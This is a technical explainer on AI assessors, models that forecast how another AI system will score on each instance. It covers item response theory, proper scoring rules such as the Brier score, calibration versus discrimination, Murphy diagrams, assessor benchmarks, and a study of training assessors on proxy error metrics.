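# What an AI assessor should optimise when scoring systems across tasks

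## What is an AI assessor, and what does it predict?

An AI assessor is a model that predicts what score another AI system will get on a particular problem, before that system attempts it. The other system is called the subject system, and it may be a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), a self-driving car or a small statistical model that forecasts electricity use. A task is a kind of problem, such as long division, and an instance is a particular problem of that kind, such as 4,816 divided by 7.

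Researchers developed assessors in response to a weakness in ordinary AI testing. An evaluator (the person or organisation that runs a test) usually scores a system on each instance in a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, and publishes the average. That average helps to rank systems, but it is much less useful for predicting how a system will do on one new instance. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time, so the 90% figure was a poor forecast for either group.

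Suppose system P solves 90% of easy instances and 10% of hard ones, while system Q solves 50% of both. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard instances, both average 50%, so a leaderboard would show a tie. But a user should choose P for an easy instance and Q for a hard one. A user who can tell easy from hard can also give P only the easy instances and get 90% of them right, whereas selecting instances this way doesn't improve Q's success rate. The tie also disappears if the mix changes. If 80% of the instances are easy, P averages 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, while Q still averages 50%.

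Such differences matter for safety. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two driving systems. One detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night, while the other performs better overall but fails at random. They judge the first safer because its operator can require a human driver after dark. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) imagine six self-driving cars with the same average score of 62.5%. For some of the cars, the outcome of a journey can be predicted from how winding the road is or how thick the fog is. Others fail in patterns that no simple function of road and fog can capture. Predictability has little value alone, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Both papers therefore weigh it against the system's success rate.

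### The definition

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the assessor as a "conditional probability estimator trained on test data". Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, write the definition out as

R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

Here π is a description of the subject system, μ is a description of the instance, R(π, μ) is the system's score on the instance, and r is one possible value of that score. The hat on the first R marks an estimate. The assessor takes descriptions of a system and an instance and returns the estimated probability of each possible score.

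The title of the 2022 paper plays on a well-known mistake in machine learning, training a system on its own test questions, which makes the test untrustworthy. An assessor is a second model, trained on the record of which test instances the subject system got right. The subject system itself never trains on the test. Testing the assessor requires results it hasn't trained on, so Pacchiardi and colleagues keep some of their data apart. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed that every deployed AI system should have its own assessor.

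The definition uses probabilities partly because scores vary from run to run. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can solve a question on one run and miss it on the next. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) therefore treats performance on a query as a success rate. If a model solves a question on seven runs out of ten, an assessor that hasn't seen the answer can do no better than forecast 0.7 for the next run.

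When a score can only be right or wrong, the probability of success describes its whole distribution. Continuous scores with different distributions can have the same expected value, which is all that many assessors return. For example, an expected score of 0.5 could mean half marks every time, or full marks half the time and zero otherwise, and the difference might matter a good deal to a hospital or a bank.

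### What goes in, and one row of training data

The description of an instance can be its raw text, a numerical summary of its words, or ratings of what it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses each of these in a separate assessor, and its ratings cover 18 kinds of demand. The description of the system can be just its name, or it can include its size and design. The assessor can be any standard prediction method, from logistic regression to a fine-tuned language model.

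*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) uses the example of a model that estimates the daily energy consumption of households. The model's owner wants to send recommendations only to households for which the estimate is likely to be good. Suppose the model estimates 14 kilowatt-hours for a household that used 11, so the squared error is (14 − 11)² = 9. One row of the assessor's training data then contains the household's features (such as floor area and number of occupants), the subject model's features, and the squared error of 9. The true consumption is needed to calculate the error, but it cannot be an input to the assessor because, as *100 instances is all you need* (2024) points out, anyone who already had the correct answer would not need to ask the system.

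With several systems and many instances, the rows come from a table of results. The table below shows how P and Q might do on four instances, where 1 means success and 0 means failure.

| System | Easy instance 1 | Easy instance 2 | Hard instance 1 | Hard instance 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls such a table a response matrix. A benchmark average keeps only the last column, while an assessor trains on the individual cells, of which this table has eight. Real tables are far larger. Truong and Koyejo's data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, cover 4,416 models and 21,176 questions, or about 93 million cells. Such data are not always available. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported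 their evaluation results.

### Averages, verifiers and self-confidence

A benchmark average can serve as a very crude assessor that gives the same forecast for every instance. Zhou and colleagues compare this kind of forecast with better ones for a competition in which AI agents solved navigation problems in a simulated arena. They report each method's error as the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. Forecasting from the average of all agents gave an error of 0.248, forecasting from each agent's own average gave 0.176, and a predictive model that also used the features of each problem gave 0.148. Most of the improvement came from distinguishing between agents, and a smaller part came from distinguishing between problems.

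A verifier, or judge, inspects a finished answer and estimates whether it is right. This is usually easier than predicting success in advance, as an assessor does, because the answer itself is evidence. But by then the operator has paid for the answer, and if the system is an agent that acts in the world, it may already have done harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues forbid the assessors in their benchmark to use the subject's answers, partly to avoid this cost and partly so that a persuasive but wrong answer cannot sway the forecast. They do allow an assessor to read the subject model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it takes in the question. An assessor may therefore look inside the subject system, as long as it makes its prediction before the system answers.

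An assessor's prediction differs from the subject system's own confidence. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. These probabilities may be quite accurate, but they don't establish whether the full answer will be correct or toxic, which the user may want to know. Obtaining them also requires running the system, and they draw only on what that one system has learned. An outside assessor can use the failures of other systems on similar instances, but this does not guarantee better forecasts. Zhou and colleagues report one comparison on older models in which self-confidence performed slightly better.

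### What people use assessors for

The most direct use of an assessor is to refuse an instance before the system attempts it. Zhou and colleagues describe a trial with four GPT-3 models that reformatted messy data. Refusing every instance with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2% on all instances to 69.2% on those that remained.

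An operator with several models can instead route each instance to the most suitable one. The router in *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) predicts each model's chance of answering correctly, p, and the cost of its answer, c. It then chooses the model with the highest V × p − c, where V is what a correct answer is worth. If V is 1 cent, a strong model with p = 0.9 and a cost of 0.4 cents yields 0.5 cents, while a weaker one with p = 0.7 and a cost of 0.1 cents yields 0.6 cents, so the weaker model gets the question. On a set of programming problems, the router reached 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at 49% of the cost of sending every problem to that model.

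Deployers can also use an assessor to monitor whether incoming requests are drifting towards work that the system does badly. An assessor needs neither the subject's output nor the means to run the subject, so external auditors can build one, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note. This gives a check on the system that does not rely on the developer's account.

### Ability and difficulty

"Easy" and "hard" have so far been bare labels. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, replaces them with numbers. Its simplest member, the one-parameter logistic model or Rasch model, assigns one number to each system and one to each instance (an "item", where a test is meant):

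P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability is a property of the subject system, and the evaluator infers it from the system's results. Difficulty is a property of the instance that lowers the chance of success. Both lie on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. When they are equal, the chance is 0.5. A system with ability 1 facing an instance of difficulty 0 has a chance of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If the difficulty rises to 3, the chance falls to about 0.12.

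System P fits this curve. If its ability is 0, and the difficulty is −2.2 for easy instances and 2.2 for hard ones, the formula returns 0.90 and 0.10. System Q does not fit, because with those same difficulties it would need an ability of −2.2 to match its results on easy instances and 2.2 to match its results on hard ones. An evaluator who fitted the model to both systems at once by the usual method, maximum likelihood, would estimate equal abilities for the two, because each solved half of the test. The model would then forecast 70% success on easy instances and 30% on hard ones for each system, which is wrong for both. The curve is a hypothesis about how systems succeed and fail, and results can contradict it. Truong and Koyejo note that a leaderboard's total score holds all the information about a system's ability if the Rasch model is true, but generally loses some if it is not.

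Where the model does hold, ability has an advantage over an average. When the share of easy instances rose, P's average moved from 50% to 74%, but its ability stayed at 0. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues for measuring capabilities because a reported capability should not change with the distribution of difficulty in the test. However, measuring ability requires knowing the difficulty of each instance, and the standard methods of item response theory estimate it from the results of systems that have already attempted that instance, which do not exist for a new one.

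### Predicting and explaining

Burden takes the term predictive validity from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who used it to mean how well a measure predicts future test scores. In AI, it means how well assessment results predict a system's performance on instances or in settings the evaluator has not yet seen. Burden considers this central to all evaluation. Anyone who declares a system fit for its purpose is predicting how it will perform later, much as a university does when it admits students based on an exam.

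Explanatory value is the extent to which results explain success and failure in a way that helps answer "what if" questions. Suppose the instances that are hard for P also happen to be long. An assessor that looks only at length will predict P's failures very well. But if someone shortens the wording without changing the underlying problem, P may still fail, while the assessor will now predict success. Tešić and colleagues see this as a general limitation of assessors. The most effective training methods do not show how each feature affects the result, and even the coefficients of a logistic regression depend on which tasks are in the data. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) makes a corresponding distinction between evaluations that report an observation, such as a percentage on a benchmark, and evaluations that infer an underlying factor, such as weak arithmetic.

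The difference can matter in practice. The organisers of the Melting Pot contest wanted to test whether AI agents cooperate. Tešić and colleagues analysed the entries and found that the leading ones tended to score well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation, and that some lower-scoring agents were better cooperators. Even an accurate forecast of the scores would therefore not have shown the organisers whether the agents cooperate.

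### Four choices

The builder of an assessor must first decide which metric it should predict. The obvious choice is the target metric, the score that the user cares about, such as the squared error in the household example. The builder could instead train the assessor on a different score, called a proxy metric, and convert its predictions afterwards. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ask whether that might work better. The builder must also choose the task population, which is the set of weighted tasks that a score is supposed to describe. P and Q tie in one population and are 24 points apart in another, and the table of results doesn't determine which population is right.

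The builder must also define difficulty. It could be the share of systems that fail an instance, the time a human expert needs to complete it, or a rating from a written rubric, and these measures can give different results for the same instance. Finally, the builder must decide whether the assessor should predict, explain, or do both. Accurate predictions are enough for an operator who routes questions between models, but a developer who wants to fix a system needs to know why it failed.

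## How should an assessor's own predictions be judged?

The loss used to score an assessor determines what it should predict. Suppose the energy model from the household example makes errors of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14 kilowatt-hours on five households that look identical to the assessor, so it must predict the same error for all five. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 4, which has a total loss of 126, compared with 146 for a prediction of 2. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 2, which has a total loss of 14, compared with 20 for a prediction of 4. The best predictions differ because squared error gives the 14 kilowatt-hour error much more influence.

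Statisticians call a loss function consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as its mean, if reporting that feature gives the lowest expected loss. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) sets out which losses are consistent for which features. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and a tilted version of absolute error is consistent for any chosen quantile. A builder who wants the 90th percentile penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. This would suit an operator who wants a figure that the error will exceed only one time in ten.

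### Proper scoring rules

When the outcome is either success (1) or failure (0), its mean is the probability of success. Its median is much less useful, because it is 1 whenever success is more likely than failure. Absolute error is a poor way to score probabilities because forecasting the median minimises it. If the true chance of success is 0.7, a forecast of q has an expected absolute error of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so the assessor would get its best expected score by forecasting certain success.

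*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a stranger case. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone will draw one at random. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A forecaster who gives all three colours a probability of 0 has a total error of only 1, even though one of the balls is certain to be drawn.

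A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The table gives the three best-known strictly proper rules for a yes/no outcome, where r is the probability forecast for the outcome that occurred and higher scores are better.

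| Rule | Score | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln r | −0.11 | −0.69 | −4.61 |
| Quadratic | 1 − 2(1 − r)² | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.96 |
| Spherical | r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. The other two are bounded. Most work on assessors uses the quadratic rule in the form of the Brier score, which is the mean of (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability of success and y is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect assessor gets 0, and one that always forecasts 0.5 gets 0.25.

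It takes two lines to prove that the Brier score is strictly proper. Let p be the true probability of success. The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expected score of a forecast q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If p is 0.7, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, and a forecast of 1 has 0.30.

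The term p(1 − p) is noise that no assessor can remove, and it makes Brier scores hard to compare between subject systems. If a system succeeds 95% of the time, an assessor that forecasts 0.95 for every instance gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without telling any two instances apart. For a system that succeeds half the time, an assessor could distinguish likely successes from likely failures and still get a worse score of 0.15. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report Winkler's rescaled version, which is 1 for a perfect assessor, 0 for one that always forecasts the system's average success rate, and negative for one that does worse than that.

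### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. An assessor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the instances with a forecast of 0.7 succeed. It discriminates if it gives successes higher probabilities than failures.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed success rate in each bin. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe two weaknesses of this measure in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and a predictor can push it towards zero by repeating the overall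 success rate.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) states the convention that ties count as one half, so an assessor that gives every instance the same forecast has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every forecast leaves the AUROC unchanged because only the order of the forecasts matters.

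Suppose a subject system attempts ten instances and succeeds on eight. Assessor A forecasts 0.8 every time. Assessor B forecasts 0.95 for each success and 0.4 for each failure, and assessor C forecasts 0.5 for each success and 0.1 for each failure. Ten instances are far too few to measure calibration, so they stand here for a large population with the same proportions.

| Assessor | Forecast on the 8 successes | Forecast on the 2 failures | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
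|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.034 | 0.12 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.42 | 1 |

A's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the other two scores are calculated the same way. A has perfect calibration but no discrimination. C separates successes from failures perfectly, but its Brier score is worse than A's because its probabilities are far too low.

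An old decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where each score comes from:

Brier score = calibration error (squared) − resolution + s(1 − s)

Here s is the overall success rate, and resolution measures how far the success rates in the bins differ from s. The last term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three assessors. A's other two terms are both zero. B and C each have a resolution of 0.16, the highest possible, so the difference between their scores of 0.034 and 0.202 is entirely due to miscalibration. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which tests how well language models' self-ratings predict their failures, reports these components together with the AUROC.

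### From forecasts to decisions

Suppose an operator uses these forecasts to decide which instances to give to the system. A success is worth 1, a failure −4, and a declined instance 0. If the chance of success is p, giving the system an instance has an expected value of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

With A, every forecast sits exactly on the threshold. The operator breaks even whether it declines everything or accepts everything, since the eight successes gain 8 and the two failures lose 8. With B, the operator accepts the eight successes and declines the two failures, gaining 8, the maximum possible. C ranks the cases perfectly, but none of its forecasts reaches 0.8, so the operator never acts and gains nothing.

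An operator with enough past results could notice that instances with a forecast of 0.5 always succeed, and correct C's forecasts accordingly. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated predictor amounts to recalibrating it. But this correction requires results from the same kind of instances, and an operator who takes C's probabilities at face value will not make it.

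C can also be as good as B for a different decision. Suppose the operator has staff to check exactly two of the ten instances by hand. The operator would naturally pick the two with the lowest forecasts, which are the two failures under both B and C. Under A the choice is random. Flores and colleagues sort metrics by the type of decision. When the number of cases to act on is fixed in advance, as with beds in an intensive care unit, only the ranking matters and the AUROC is a reasonable summary. When the operator can decide each case separately, the probabilities themselves matter, and a proper scoring rule fits better.

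### Every proper scoring rule is a mix of thresholds

The operator's threshold of 0.8 came from the costs. In general, if a success gains g and a failure costs l, acting pays when pg is greater than (1 − p)l, or in other words when p is above

θ = l / (g + l)

Compared with someone who knew the outcomes in advance, the operator can lose money in two ways. Acting on a failure costs l, and declining a success forgoes g. Dividing both amounts by g + l turns them into θ and 1 − θ. This gives a score for a single threshold, which Ehm and colleagues write as

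S_θ(q, y) = θ if y = 0 and q > θ
S_θ(q, y) = 1 − θ if y = 1 and q ≤ θ
S_θ(q, y) = 0 otherwise

Lower scores are better. The rule is proper because the true probability always falls on the correct side of the threshold, but it isn't strictly proper because many other forecasts fall on that side too. For example, with a threshold of 0.8, forecasts of 0.81 and 0.99 lead to the same action and receive the same score.

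The next step is to add up these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight. A failed instance with forecast q has a cost of θ at every threshold below q, and a successful one has a cost of 1 − θ at every threshold from q upwards. With a weight of 2, the totals are

2 ∫₀^q θ dθ = q² for a failure, and 2 ∫_q^1 (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − q)² for a success

The Brier score measures an operator's average loss when the operator's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

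Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that, apart from some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes/no outcome is a weighted mix of single-threshold scores, and every such mix is proper. The rules differ only in their weights. Gneiting and Raftery give the logarithmic score's weight at threshold θ as 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. The logarithmic score therefore gives most weight to decisions in which one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. By the same theorem, the spherical score's weight is about 2.8 times as high at 0.5 as at 0 or 1.

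Anyone who picks a proper scoring rule is choosing which decisions count, whether or not they intend to. Levinstein argues this using the example of a person who thinks the chance of rain is 0.3 but doesn't yet know whether the forecast will matter for taking an umbrella, driving instead of walking, or accepting a bet. The right rule for this person depends on which of these choices is likely to come up.

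The weights can reverse a ranking. A second operator gains 3 from each success and loses 1 from each failure, so its threshold is 0.25. With A or B, this operator accepts all ten instances and gains 24 − 2 = 22. With C, it declines the two failures and gains 24, so C is now the best assessor to use even though it has the worst Brier score.

Medical statisticians have long objected to the Brier score on similar grounds. Flores and colleagues discuss a critique by Assel and others, who argued that the score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. For a decision such as whether to biopsy a lymph node, the plausible thresholds might run from 5% to 20%. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging losses over only the plausible range. In the worked example, thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 give average losses of 0 for B, 0.135 for A and 0.16 for C. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4 give 0 for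 C and 0.05 for A and B. To use this bounded score, a user needs a rough idea of how harmful each kind of error is, which is often all they have.

### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator who doesn't know the costs can plot an assessor's average single-threshold score against the threshold θ, across all values of θ. Ehm and colleagues call this chart a Murphy diagram. The area under the curve is half the assessor's Brier score.

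A's curve rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 0.16 at a threshold of 0.8, then falls back to 0 at a threshold of 1. B's curve follows A's up to 0.4, drops to 0, and rejoins A's at 0.95. It is never above A's, so B dominates A. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted mix of these heights, so B does at least as well as A under all of them, however much each kind of error matters to the user. The curves of B and C cross, with C lower between 0.1 and 0.4 and B lower between 0.5 and 0.95, so neither dominates the other and the choice between them depends on the user.

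In theory, if two forecasters both make ideal use of their information, and one has everything the other has and more, the better-informed forecaster is guaranteed to dominate. An ideal assessor that knows the subject system's name and reads each question would therefore dominate an ideal one that knows only the name. Real assessors are not ideal, and Ehm and colleagues cite several empirical studies in which different proper rules ranked the same forecasters differently. Because of sampling error, a curve that lies slightly below another on a few hundred instances may not stay below it on a larger sample, so their diagram comparing two methods of forecasting wind speed shows 95% confidence bands around the difference. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use Murphy diagrams and several proper scoring rules to compare statistical models of how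 AI success falls as software tasks get longer.

### Benchmarks that score assessors

Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for assessors. PredictaBoard, from Pacchiardi and colleagues, scores pairs of a language model and an assessor for it. The assessors train on results from MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. PredictaBoard tests them on a held-out part of that set, then on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning problems from which they have seen no results. The first release combined 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, making 492 pairs. Each assessor used one of four ways of turning a question's text into numbers and one of three standard classifiers.

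Its main tool is the accuracy-rejection curve. The evaluator rejects the instances with the lowest forecasts, a few at a time, and plots the language model's accuracy on those that remain. The curve shows the largest share of instances an operator could accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region. In the ten-instance example, with a limit of 5% errors, it is 80% for B and C and zero for A. Its size depends on the model's accuracy as well as the assessor.

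Most of the assessors did about as well as chance on AUROC and about as well as a constant forecast on Winkler's score. The best few reached roughly 0.7 on AUROC and 0.15 on Winkler's score. The most accurate language model answered 75% of MMLU-Pro correctly, so the best pairs could accept many questions at a limit of 20% errors. At 10% they could accept far fewer, and the ranking of the pairs changed with the limit. Scores were lower on BIG-Bench Hard, where different pairs did best. The assessors were simple baselines tested on models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how hard the problem is for simple methods than of what assessors can do now.

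Like the AUROC, an accuracy-rejection curve depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure calibration. C does as well as B because the curve shows that the cut-off should lie between 0.1 and 0.5, but an operator who must set the cut-off before seeing any results lacks that information. It therefore helps to read the curve alongside a score that penalises miscalibration, as PredictaBoard's results allow. In those results, XGBoost did worse than the other two classifiers on Winkler's score, which Pacchiardi and colleagues take as a sign of poor calibration.

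AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* describes a more recent contest that ranks assessors by a single number. Each entry predicts whether AI systems will answer questions correctly on benchmarks kept out of the public training data. It predicts after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 graded answers from the system on that benchmark. The organisers compute the Brier score at each of these six stages and average the scores, giving the first and last half weight. They report calibration error only as a diagnostic, because it is sensitive to sample size.

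Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, entered an assessor that never looks at the question. It starts from a prior success rate m, taken from public results, and after n graded answers with s successes it forecasts

(2m + s) / (2 + n)

If m is 0.5 and the system has answered 22 of 31 questions correctly, the forecast for every remaining question is 23/33, or about 0.70. In its one online run, the entry scored 0.188, about a quarter lower than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. On a public set of 79 system-benchmark pairs, its Brier score fell from 0.253 with no graded answers to 0.174 with 31, and its calibration error fell from 0.241 to 0.061.

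Within any one benchmark, this entry is equivalent to assessor A. It learns the system's success rate but cannot rank one question above another, so its AUROC there would be 0.5. An assessor can therefore get a low Brier score in the contest just by knowing how good a system is overall.

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) found a similar imbalance in their own contest entry. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to estimate each system's accuracy from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions. In five trial runs on the contest's hidden benchmarks, this lowered the Brier score of predictions made before the first graded answer from 0.250 to 0.199. In simulations, the estimates of systems' accuracy lowered that score from 0.250 to 0.221, whereas ratings of question difficulty lowered it only to 0.244.

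### Several measures or one

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that every benchmark should publish a calibration score next to its main score. They looked at the public reports for nine recent families of language models and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no figures for calibration. They point out that most benchmarks already collect what is needed to calculate it. They are writing about the models' own confidence, but the argument also applies to assessors. The same Brier score of 0.2 could come from an assessor like C, which needs only recalibration, or from one that can't tell instances apart and needs better inputs. The builder needs the components of the score to tell which it is.

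Reporting several measures is less helpful to someone who must choose one assessor. In the ten-instance example, A has the best calibration error, B has the best Brier score, and C ties for the best AUROC, so the builder of each could claim first place. Flores and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with the decision to be made and choose a metric that suits it. Current practice is different. In their automated survey of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common metric at two and AUROC at the third, while fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% the logarithmic score. Accuracy gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, although they are seldom equally harmful.

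When the costs are known, the argument for one measure is strong. The first operator should choose B because it gains 8, and any advantage C has at other thresholds is no reason to reconsider. But a single-threshold score ignores everything about a forecast except which side of the threshold it falls on. It therefore needs more instances to distinguish two good assessors, and it can become out of date as soon as the costs change. If an evaluator publishes results for many unknown users, no single weighting will suit them all. The evaluator can instead publish the Murphy diagram, or better still the individual forecasts and outcomes, from which each user can calculate the losses at their own threshold.

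## Should an assessor be trained on the metric its user cares about?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call an assessor trained directly on the target metric a target assessor, and one trained on a proxy metric a proxy assessor. In the household energy example, where the target is squared error, a proxy assessor might learn to predict absolute errors. If it predicts an error of 3 kilowatt-hours for a household, the builder squares this to get a predicted squared error of 9.

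The extra step may help because squaring lets a few enormous errors dominate the training data, and an assessor trained on squared errors may learn little about the other households. A measure that grows more slowly could make the general pattern easier to find. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this idea on twenty datasets, and some proxies did beat direct training. However, they evaluated only how well the assessors ranked instances, which limits what a builder can conclude.

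### Six ways to measure an error

For subject systems that estimate a number, every measure in the study starts from the residual e, which is the estimate minus the true value. There are three signed errors:

Simple: e
Squared: e × |e|
Logistic: 2 / (1 + exp(−B × e)) − 1, where B = ln 3 / (mean absolute error)

A positive value means the estimate was too high, and a negative value means it was too low. Removing the sign gives the absolute error, the ordinary squared error and the unsigned logistic error.

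The constant B adjusts the logistic error to the scale of the dataset, so that errors in house prices and in the age of shellfish are comparable. An error equal to the subject's mean absolute error always scores 0.5. Errors two, three and four times as large score 0.8, 0.93 and 0.98, and no error can score more than 1. Under squared error, by contrast, an error four times the mean counts sixteen times as much as one equal to the mean.

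To turn a predicted logistic error L back into an absolute error, the builder calculates

|e| = (1/B) × ln((1 + L) / (1 − L))

and squares the result if the target is squared error. If the mean absolute error is 4 kilowatt-hours, a prediction of 0.5 converts to an error of 4 and a squared error of 16. The conversion is very steep near 1. A prediction of 0.98 becomes a squared error of 280, and a prediction of 0.99 becomes 371. A prediction of 1 or more, which a linear regression can easily produce, has no equivalent at all.

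The three unsigned errors all rank instances in the same order as each other, and so do the three signed errors. A signed error contains more information than an unsigned one, because the sign can be dropped but not recovered. This might suggest that an assessor should learn to predict signed errors.

For subject systems that choose between two classes, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores. The assessor predicts the score that the subject's forecast will earn. All three scores rise with r, the probability that the subject gave to the correct class, so one score can be converted into another by solving for r. For example, a predicted logarithmic score of −0.105 corresponds to r = 0.9, and hence to a quadratic score of 0.98.

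### The experiment

The ten regression datasets ranged from 145 software projects to 43,597 songs, and the ten classification datasets from about 11,000 instances to 500,000. The subject systems used five algorithms, all based on decision trees: single trees, random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues varied settings such as tree depth to obtain 255 versions for each dataset. Every version trained on 70% of the instances and made predictions for the other 30%.

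Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used those predictions as data for the assessors. They split them 70/30 again, this time by instance, so that no household appeared in both the training and test sets, even with a different subject system. The same 255 systems appear in both sets, so the experiment tests whether assessors can handle new instances, but not whether they can handle new systems.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used four kinds of assessor for regression: XGBoost, linear regression, Bayesian ridge regression and a small neural network. They scored each one by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the predicted losses with the order of the actual ones. It is 1 when the orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

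They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for each ρ by bootstrapping, which means recalculating ρ on many random resamples of the data. If the proxy and target assessors' intervals overlapped on a dataset, the result was a tie. Otherwise, the assessor with the higher ρ won. A proxy assessor's net score is its wins minus its losses, so it runs from −10 to +10. A net score of +3 could mean three wins and seven ties, or six wins, three losses and a tie.

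### What they found

The table gives net scores from the regression datasets, with XGBoost as the assessor.

| Assessor trained to predict | Target | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned logistic error | Absolute error | +3 |
| Unsigned logistic error | Squared error | +8 |
| Signed logistic error | Signed simple error | +4 |
| Signed logistic error | Signed squared error | +7 |
| Signed squared error | Squared error | −9 |

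The logistic error was the best proxy in both groups. Absolute error was also a better proxy for squared error than squared error itself. Signed errors did badly as proxies for unsigned ones. On all ten datasets, an assessor trained on the signed simple error ranked absolute errors worse than the direct assessor did. (In one sentence, the paper attributes this failure to "unsigned" proxies, but the adjacent symbols and the numbers that follow refer to signed ones.) Results were similar for the other three kinds of assessor.

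In classification, the logarithmic score was the best proxy. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that when the target was the quadratic score, training on the logarithmic score beat training on the target itself on 8 of the 10 datasets. When the target was the spherical score, training on the logarithmic score beat training on the target on 9 datasets, and training on the quadratic score did so on 7.

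The 7 is a count of datasets, and the 8 and 9 presumably are too, although the regression results are given as net scores. Converting predictions from one score to the other leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot change ρ, which is a rank correlation. Testing either the quadratic or the spherical score as a proxy for the other therefore compares the same two correlations, and the two net scores must be equal and opposite. The spherical proxy has a net score of −4, so the quadratic proxy must have +4, which matches seven wins and three losses.

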